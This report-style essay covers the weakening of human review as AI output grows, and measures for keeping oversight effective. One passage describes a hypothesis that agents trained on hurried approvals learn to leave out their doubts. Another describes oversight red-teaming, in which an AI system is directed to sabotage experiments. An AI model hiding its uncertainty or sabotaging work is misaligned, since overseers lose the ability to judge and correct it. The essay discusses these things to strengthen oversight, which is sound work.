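Companies that get a better model usually give it more work. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs a month, 2% of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors. Of the 20 errors, 4 reach customers. The company then switches to a model that makes mistakes half as often and has it produce 2,000 outputs a month. There are again 20 errors, but the reviewer now catches only 60% of them, so 8 reach customers. Despite the better model, 0.4% of outputs still reach customers with an error, and twice as many customers receive one.

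The fall in the hit rate from 80% to 60% is an assumption, but a lack of time could easily produce it. With the false alarm rates from the earlier example, the reviewer objects to 114 outputs in the first month, 16 of them wrong and 98 right. If the reviewer kept the same threshold after output doubled, they would have 214 objections to follow up. Objecting less readily reduces that to 111. A reviewer who has time for about 110 objections a month may therefore end up with the lower hit rate without deciding to be less careful.

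The best data on how review changes when output grows come from programming. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analyses changes to open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. It compares early 2024, when its methods detected no AI-written changes, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end of that period, at least 17% of changes showed traces of AI use, and the typical regular contributor was submitting 183% more code than in early 2024.

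Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use, the same as in 2024. The rate for changes with detected AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. Review was less common for 42 accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes with automated tools. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' changes, down from about 50%, although the rate was around 40% in projects that were active throughout.

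However, per 1,000 lines of code, human reviewers wrote only 36% as many comments on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. At these rates, a contributor who submits 2.8 times as much code receives between 1.0 and 1.3 times as many comments in total. This estimate is rough because it combines the typical contributor's output with an average over all changes, but it is what one would expect if reviewers had about as much attention to give as before and spread it over nearly three times as much code.

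Reviewers could leave fewer comments without letting more errors through, because AI-written code may contain more routine lines that need no comment, and automated tools may have dealt with small problems before a person looked. Comments are also a crude measure of checking, since most comments in the older Microsoft study weren't about defects. Bodkin and colleagues did not count the defects reviewers missed, so their figures are good evidence of a heavier load but only suggestive of weaker checks.

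Companies that develop AI may have moved further from reading code than these open-source projects. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also report that in August 2026 Anthropic classed 26% of its research and development work as led by Claude, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues are worried because the person can do this without understanding how the result works.

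### The ironies of automation

Engineers met this problem in factories and power stations long before language models existed. Bainbridge (1983) described how, once a machine runs the process, the operator's job is to monitor the machine and, if something goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires the manual skill to control the process, and working out what has failed requires understanding it. An operator who rarely runs the process gets little practice in either.

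Bainbridge called such results the ironies of automation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the first, that the human contribution becomes more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced. An unskilled person can't even monitor the system, because they wouldn't know what to look for. Sterz and colleagues point out another irony, that organisations often introduce an AI system because it outperforms people and then ask those same people to supervise it.

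Taking over from an automated system is much easier in an office than in a factory because there is usually more time. A lawyer who doubts a clause can usually take an hour to look it up, while an operator may have only seconds to stabilise a reactor. But the lawyer gets no alarm for a bad clause, as an operator usually would for a failing reactor, and so depends more on noticing the problem unprompted.

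Bainbridge's operator could also call someone more experienced. A junior who approves contracts that a model drafted can do the same as long as the firm still employs lawyers who learned by drafting contracts themselves. A firm that has spent fifteen years hiring few juniors and teaching them little may have no such lawyers left. This is an inference from the evidence on mentoring and hiring, and no study has followed a firm long enough to test it.

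### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem is worse with AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task by themselves. The user may have to follow an agent's plan, reasoning, tool choices and file changes while doing their own work, whereas a chatbot gives them one answer to read. The agent also repeatedly interrupts them to ask for permission. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue.

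According to Mitchell and colleagues, "oversight degrades the overseer" because tired overseers take shortcuts, and handing over the work gradually erodes the skills and awareness they need to judge it. They also fear a feedback loop. Suppose an agent can present a plan either with its three doubtful assumptions listed or as a short, confident summary. A tired user will probably approve the summary sooner. If the developer then trains the agent on users' approvals, the agent will learn to leave out its doubts, and the next user will have even less information for judging the plan.

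Theirs is a position paper with no data of its own, and the evidence for its steps varies a great deal:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Repeated requests make people approve without looking | Mostly users' own accounts, with no measured rate of missed errors |
| Overseers rely on shortcuts | Research on experienced developers, some of whom assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests |
| Their skills fade | Mixed results, with better evidence for beginners than for experts |
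| Careless approvals train agents to be harder to oversee | A hypothesis, with indirect support from research on flattery |

Mitchell and colleagues also rely on a study of brain recordings from people who wrote essays with a language model. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) treats that study as suggestive at most, because it had only 54 participants and other researchers have since published a critique of its analysis and reporting.

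The slogan is also broader than the argument behind it. Checking someone else's work can teach the checker a good deal, as reviewers at Microsoft reported. Any harm comes from approving work without engaging with it and from no longer doing any of it oneself. An overseer who reviews work carefully and still does some of it might not get worse at all.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns documents for the user to judge, they argue, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often faster than anyone can follow. People also need to find out about their mistakes in order to adapt, and an agent's user may not discover a wrongly deleted file for months.

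### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes several of these conditions legal duties. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it at work. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and education.

Article 4 applies to AI systems in general and concerns staff's knowledge of AI, or "AI literacy". The European Union weakened it in an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level in any individual.

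The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
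- interrupt it safely, for instance with a stop button.

Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people from biometric data, such as images of their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Exceptions are possible in policing, migration and border control.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets the deployer's main duty, which is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These requirements are close to the list in Sterz and colleagues, and "support" could reasonably include enough time.

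Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For some of these products, the European Commission may also limit the requirements where other EU law protects people equally well. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards describing how to comply. Only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's online timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated that month.

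None of the three articles specifies how many outputs one person may review, what share of errors they should catch, or how well they should be able to do the task without AI. A deployer could train its reviewers and give them full authority, then send each one 2,000 outputs a month. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as "necessary support". Most of the everyday uses in this report's earlier examples, such as bookkeeping and drafting contracts, would probably not count as high-risk, so of the three articles, only the weakened Article 4 would apply to them.

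### Green's objection to oversight rules

Rules that require human oversight may do harm if people can't carry it out. Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that the available evidence suggested people could not do what the policies expected. Green also found that, as a result, the policies gave a "false sense of security" that made it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, and for vendors and agencies to avoid blame when those systems caused harm.

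Suppose a welfare office buys software that wrongly rejects 5% of claims. If the office adds a human reviewer, it can tell the public that a person looks at every case instead of having to defend that error rate, even if the reviewer has two minutes per case and overturns almost no decisions. When a claimant complains, the office can blame the reviewer. Bodkin and colleagues mention the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position, who absorbs the blame for a system they could neither understand nor control.

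Green has since cited overseers' tight schedules and heavy caseloads as a practical reason oversight fails (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). The objection applies outside Europe too, because American proposals for AI in government also treat human review as the default safeguard, according to Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026).

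The AI Act partly addresses Green's criticism. It requires the person overseeing a system to have competence and authority, not just to be present, and it gives the provider separate duties that a human reviewer's involvement doesn't satisfy. But Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that any proposed oversight works, before submitting both to democratic review. Articles 14 and 26 don't require comparable evidence.

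Green's two claims also need separate support. The first is about what people can do, which varies with the task and the reviewer. Sterz and colleagues note that operators have caught automated systems' errors in some studies and failed to in others. The second is about how institutions behave, and it follows only where the first is true. If reviewers in a particular office do catch most errors, a rule requiring their review gives the public real protection.

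### Whether better models make human review unnecessary

The simplest reply to these worries is that people will have fewer errors to catch. If an automated check finds 80% of the 20 errors in the 2,000 outputs, 4 remain without any human review, half as many as the overloaded reviewer left. A reviewer who then catches 60% of those 4 would remove 2.4 more on average, but also raise about 99 false alarms. Unless an error costs more than about 40 times as much as a false alarm, the company would do better to drop the reviewer, even before counting the reviewer's salary.

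Having a person approve every output is hard to justify for routine work in which errors do little harm and are easy to reverse. Margondai and colleagues find that people and AI systems together often do worse than the better of the two alone, although most of the experiments involved systems older and simpler than current language models. The Swedish breast-screening trial also omitted many second readings, with no sign of harm.

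The calculation assumes that the automated check finds 80% of the first model's errors. It will find far fewer if both models tend to miss the same things. The check is also limited by the information it has. Software can confirm that the accountant's entries balance, but it can't detect that a customer is still waiting for delivery unless it has access to the delivery records. Output may also pass every check and still be useless if someone gave the model the wrong instructions.

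A model's most impressive results are also a poor guide to how often it fails. Margondai and colleagues cite Ord's 2025 analysis, which found that the tasks models could complete 80% of the time were only about a quarter as long as those they could complete half the time. Models have become far more capable since then, but a company deciding whether to drop its reviewers still needs to know how reliable the model is at the company's own work.

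To be 95% confident that fewer than one AI output in 1,000 is wrong, a company has to examine about 3,000 outputs and find no errors. That assumes its checkers would notice every error. If they notice only 60%, the number rises to about 5,000. In some jobs, later events reveal the mistakes, as when a cancer appears after a clear scan. In others, such as legal advice or forecasting, an error may stay hidden for years, and the only way to estimate the error rate is to ask people who can recognise one.

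Weaker checkers also make a model look better than it is. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so the company records an error rate of 0.8%. If the reviewers later catch only 60%, the recorded rate falls by a quarter, to 0.6%, even though the model hasn't changed. The company may take the drop as a reason to cut back on review.

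## Which measures keep human checks working

When reviewers report fewer errors, the AI model may have improved, or the reviewers may be missing more. A company could check by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. It could also act before the review stage, for instance by making it easier for staff to ask each other questions. Airports have used some of these measures for years, while others have only been recommended or proposed.

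| Where tested | Measure | Link it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| At work | Planted errors (airports) | Weaker oversight |
| At work | Limits on volume and shift length (airports) | Weaker oversight |
| At work | Human approval according to risk (one software team) | Weaker oversight |
| Classroom or laboratory | Explanations instead of solutions | Less teaching, weaker skill |
| Laboratory | Recording one's own answer first | Weaker oversight |
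| Laboratory | AI conversations that colleagues can see | Fewer questions |
| Laboratory | A second reviewer who works independently | Fewer second checks |
| Only proposed or advised | Named people to ask | Fewer questions |
| Only proposed or advised | Scheduled work without AI | Weaker skill |
| Only proposed or advised | Senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes | Fewer second checks |
| Only proposed or advised | Comprehension audits | Weaker oversight |

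### Keeping colleagues in contact

The easiest measure is probably to move the AI assistant from a private window into a channel the whole team can read. In a vignette experiment by Chow and colleagues, people who used AI where colleagues could see it stayed more interested in a colleague's help than those who used it privately. Someone reading the channel might also notice a mistake that nobody had asked about. But users lose privacy, and those who like asking a model because they don't feel judged may take their awkward questions to a chatbot on their own phone, where neither colleagues nor the company can see them.

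A company can also name a person to ask about each system or subject. Amazon has described an incident on its shopping site in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company says the cause had nothing to do with AI and blames its systems for letting one team's error spread too far. But a colleague responsible for that part of the wiki might have known it was out of date. Naming people should make asking less awkward, since answering becomes part of their job, but this is a guess. It also adds to their workload, which a team could limit by setting aside a few fixed hours a week for questions.

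Neither measure guarantees that anyone checks the finished work, so a company can have important work reviewed by someone who has not consulted the same model. The reviewer reads the contract or the delivery records before opening the model's version.

In the earlier example of two colleagues who trust the same model, both were wrong on 3.2% of questions. If one of them worked without the model and got 20% of questions wrong, both would be wrong on only 0.8%. But that colleague would also dispute about a fifth of the other's correct answers, and settling those disputes would take too much time for routine work.

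Nobody seems to have tested reviewers who avoid a model their colleagues use. The closest evidence is the 2026 trial of nurses' double checks, which did not involve AI. Only the more experienced nurses gained from a second check, so it matters whom a company chooses as reviewers.

### Answering before the model does

A reviewer working alone can stay somewhat independent of the model by writing down an answer before seeing the model's. Researchers call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think when they might otherwise accept the output. Other versions make people wait for the AI's answer or show it only if they ask.

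Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three versions with 199 people, who chose how to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Participants followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often with a forcing step than with an explanation alone. The steps helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more, so the reviewers who most need them may benefit least.

In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), participants also gave their lowest ratings to the steps that reduced over-reliance most. A company that chooses its software by user satisfaction will therefore tend to remove the most effective ones. It is unclear how to adapt these steps to long texts. Before seeing the model's answer, a reviewer can note in ten seconds whether a deposit is revenue, but can't draft a whole contract.

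In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This looks more like a lower threshold for objecting than a better ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. The extra step did not lengthen the task. However, when these radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. A measure that protects one person's judgement could therefore weaken peer checking, and a company might need a rule that sends unresolved disagreements to a colleague.

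People don't always keep a correct answer they gave before seeing the model's. The dermatology physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues all answered first, but they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that conflicted with the model's. Knowing that they will have to justify the final decision may help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias.

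It is also unclear whether judging the evidence before seeing the AI's verdict teaches people anything that lasts, since it had no detectable benefit eight days later in the experiment with 552 American adults. Trattner has proposed a fuller trial with four groups: one sees the AI's verdict first, one judges the evidence first, one practises without AI, and one does something unrelated. All four would later judge new claims unaided.

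### Practising without AI

Aviation regulators were worried about fading skills before language models were widely used. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, in training and on ordinary flights when the workload is low. It warned that constant use of automatic systems could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly from trouble. The European regulator gave similar advice that year. Both let airlines decide how much practice was enough.

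This advice addresses flying by hand, the skill that had held up best in the pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested. If an office set aside time each month for accountants to work with the model turned off, they would do better to spend it deciding how to book difficult deposits. Having them type journal entries by hand would copy aviation too literally and preserve little of value.

If AI lets people work one and a half times as fast, working without it one day in five lowers their weekly output by about 7%. The benefit is harder to estimate because no study described here has tested such a schedule in an office. The Polish and Japanese endoscopists did about half of their colonoscopies without AI, and it still isn't certain that all of them kept their skill.

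How people use AI for the rest of the week may matter more than a weekly day without it. With the invented numbers used earlier for the skill formula, someone who works unaided one day in five settles at 20 points if they copy the AI's work on the other four days and learn nothing from it. If assisted work teaches them half as much as unaided work, they settle at 60. Even without the unaided day they would settle at 50, which suggests that one day a week without AI can't make up for four days of copying.

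This is a reason to ask a model for hints or explanations instead of solutions, which seemed to preserve learning in several of the experiments described earlier. The kind of explanation may matter too. Trattner cites a 2025 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people who recommended exercises did better on their own afterwards if the AI had contrasted its choice with the one a person would probably have made, instead of only arguing for its own.

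Employees with deadlines often skip an AI assistant's explanation. A firm could set up its assistant to give trainees hints by default and let them ask for a full answer when a client is waiting. The hints would slow trainees somewhat, but only on work the firm wants them to learn from.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

Airports test baggage screeners with software that adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds or fails to respond, the software reveals that the threat was fake. The airport learns what share of threats each screener catches, which it could not learn from real bombs because they are too rare.

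The images might also keep screeners alert. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers who searched cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In 2007, the researchers found that people missed more rare targets because their threshold for reporting one had risen. Several attempts to lower the threshold failed, but short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback lowered it, and it stayed lower when targets became rare again.

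Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used the fictitious threats to study screeners at work over four months. Screeners caught a smaller share of them on long shifts with many bags a minute, and the decline began within the first ten minutes of these shifts. The study supports using planted errors to measure checking, but it provides little evidence on whether they improve it, because it didn't compare screeners who saw planted threats with screeners who saw none.

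A company could also test reviewers by planting errors in a model's output, for example by changing a deposit from a liability to revenue before the entry reaches the accountant. The planted errors have to resemble the model's own, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes. Somebody also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that reviewers miss, so that they don't reach customers. Staff may resent the tests if managers use the results to punish them.

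Planting too many errors could also make reviewers object too often. The reviewer in the signal detection example has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and sets the best threshold for a model that is wrong 1% of the time. Among 2,000 outputs, this reviewer catches 42% of the 20 errors and raises about 28 false alarms. If the company adds 40 planted errors and the reviewer adjusts to the new error rate of about 3%, the reviewer will catch 64% of the real errors but raise about 98 false alarms. Catching roughly four more real errors is worth 70 more false alarms only if a missed error does more than about 16 times as much harm as a false alarm, or if the reviewer was too reluctant to object before the errors were planted.

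AI developers can test their oversight by planting a more dangerous kind of error, sabotage by an AI system. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues, called oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage experiments and observes whether the company's usual oversight catches it. As described, the proposal mostly tests automated monitoring, but the same exercise could test the people who approve an agent's work.

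### Asking people to explain what they approved

A reviewer may catch every planted error and still not understand the system the AI-written code belongs to. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits to test this understanding at frontier AI companies. An auditor picks a piece of work, such as a new training method, and questions the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis.

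The people get little notice, so they can't study up on work they approved without reading. In a meeting of at most about 90 minutes, they explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse anything or compose answers. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of them must be able to answer questions, but no single person has to know everything. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers in general often can't.

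The auditors would then pass the work, pass it with conditions, or fail it. After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the people responsible have caught up. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues want no consequences for individuals, partly because fear would encourage cheating and partly to avoid scapegoating.

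Auditing a sample is enough to detect a widespread problem. If a share f of all work would fail, and the auditors choose at random, the number of audits they need for a given chance of finding at least one failure is:

audits needed = ln(1 − chance of finding a failure) ÷ ln(1 − f)

If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. A company that can do 17 audits every three months would therefore find a general loss of understanding quickly, but would probably miss a problem confined to a few teams unless the auditors looked for warning signs such as unusually short reviews.

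If three people attend each meeting, 17 audits take about 77 hours of their time per quarter, which is little for a large laboratory. The auditors' time costs more, because they must know the field as well as the people they question do and study each piece of work beforehand. Auditors who depend on the company for income or access may also be reluctant to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest using outside auditors whom the company doesn't choose.

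No company has tried the audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues call the grading criteria immature. Nobody knows whether people who pass catch more errors than people who fail. A pilot could test this fairly cheaply by giving both groups the same planted errors. Ordinary firms might try a smaller version. For example, a partner could pick one approved contract a month and ask the junior who approved it why each risky clause is there.

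### Limiting and organising review

All of these measures depend on reviewers having time to look. The airport results support limiting both pace and duration, and European security rules already restrict screeners to about 20 minutes of X-ray images at a stretch, followed by at least ten minutes away from them. Approving an agent's requests is also repetitive, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue, though they did not test either measure. Rotation probably suits short, similar decisions better than long documents, because a lawyer who leaves a contract after 20 minutes has to reread it later.

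Software companies already seem short of review time. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 14% said their organisation had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits from such answers.

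If a company caps how many outputs each person reviews, it has to hire more reviewers, produce less, or let some outputs through without a human check. Gaube and colleagues describe dividing the work so that front-line radiologists review the AI's output and a senior radiologist audits their decisions. Requiring a senior's approval for every AI-assisted change would be stricter, but it would take up the time of senior staff, who have the least to spare. A senior is more likely to see what is wrong with a change, and the junior can learn from the review if the senior explains the objections.

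After four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week in March 2026, press reports said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement. However, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents in which Amazon promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that Amazon also began a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews.

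None of these accounts includes outage figures from after the reset, so they can't establish whether it worked. In October, a memo to Amazon's engineers advised judging them by long-term outcomes. Review quotas give reviewers a good reason to hurry, and according to *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), the memo warned that using counts of code changes and reviews as targets could do harm.

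The team at Anthropic that develops Claude Code, a programming agent, has published results for its rule on when people must review code, though the rule mostly reduces human review. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) explains that Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. Automated tests and several AI reviewers check each change, and software then determines from its risk whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. New features go to Anthropic's own staff first, and the team can quickly switch them off.

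From June to September 2026, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%. If the number of changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have undone about 20% more changes in total. Even so, the results suggest that a team can focus human attention on risky changes without an obvious rise in failures.

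There was no comparison group, and Claude may have improved over the summer. The team undoes a change only after somebody notices a problem, so unnoticed errors make the rule look better than it is. Claude both writes and reviews most of the code, which makes shared blind spots more likely. Wang acknowledges that code review also spreads understanding of the code through the team. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team says nobody now keeps a complete picture of the code. Comprehension audits would test how much that matters.

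### Two measures for a team of ten

Suppose ten people approve 2,000 of a model's outputs a month, 20 of which are wrong. They catch 12 of the errors and miss 8. Their manager can spare 20 hours a month for two new measures and makes these guesses about what each would achieve:

| Measure | Hours a month | Extra errors caught a month |
|---|---|---|
| Independent second reader for the riskiest 200 outputs | 15 | 2 |
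| Own answer first on the same 200 outputs | 10 | 1 |
| Forty planted errors | 4 | 1 |
| Regular practice without AI | 10 | None at first |

The second reader and the planted errors fit into 19 hours and would together catch nearly three of the eight missed errors, more than any other pair within the budget. The planted errors also test the manager's guesses. With forty of them, the manager can measure a catch rate of 60% to within about 15 percentage points, and with three months' worth, to within about 9. If the second reader catches almost nothing, the manager can spend the second reader's 15 hours on something else.

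The choice could be different if half the team were newcomers who had never done the work without a model. Practicing without AI and answering first would use all 20 hours, and the team would catch only one more error a month at first. These two measures might still be the better pair, because the team will need some of those newcomers as second readers in a few years.
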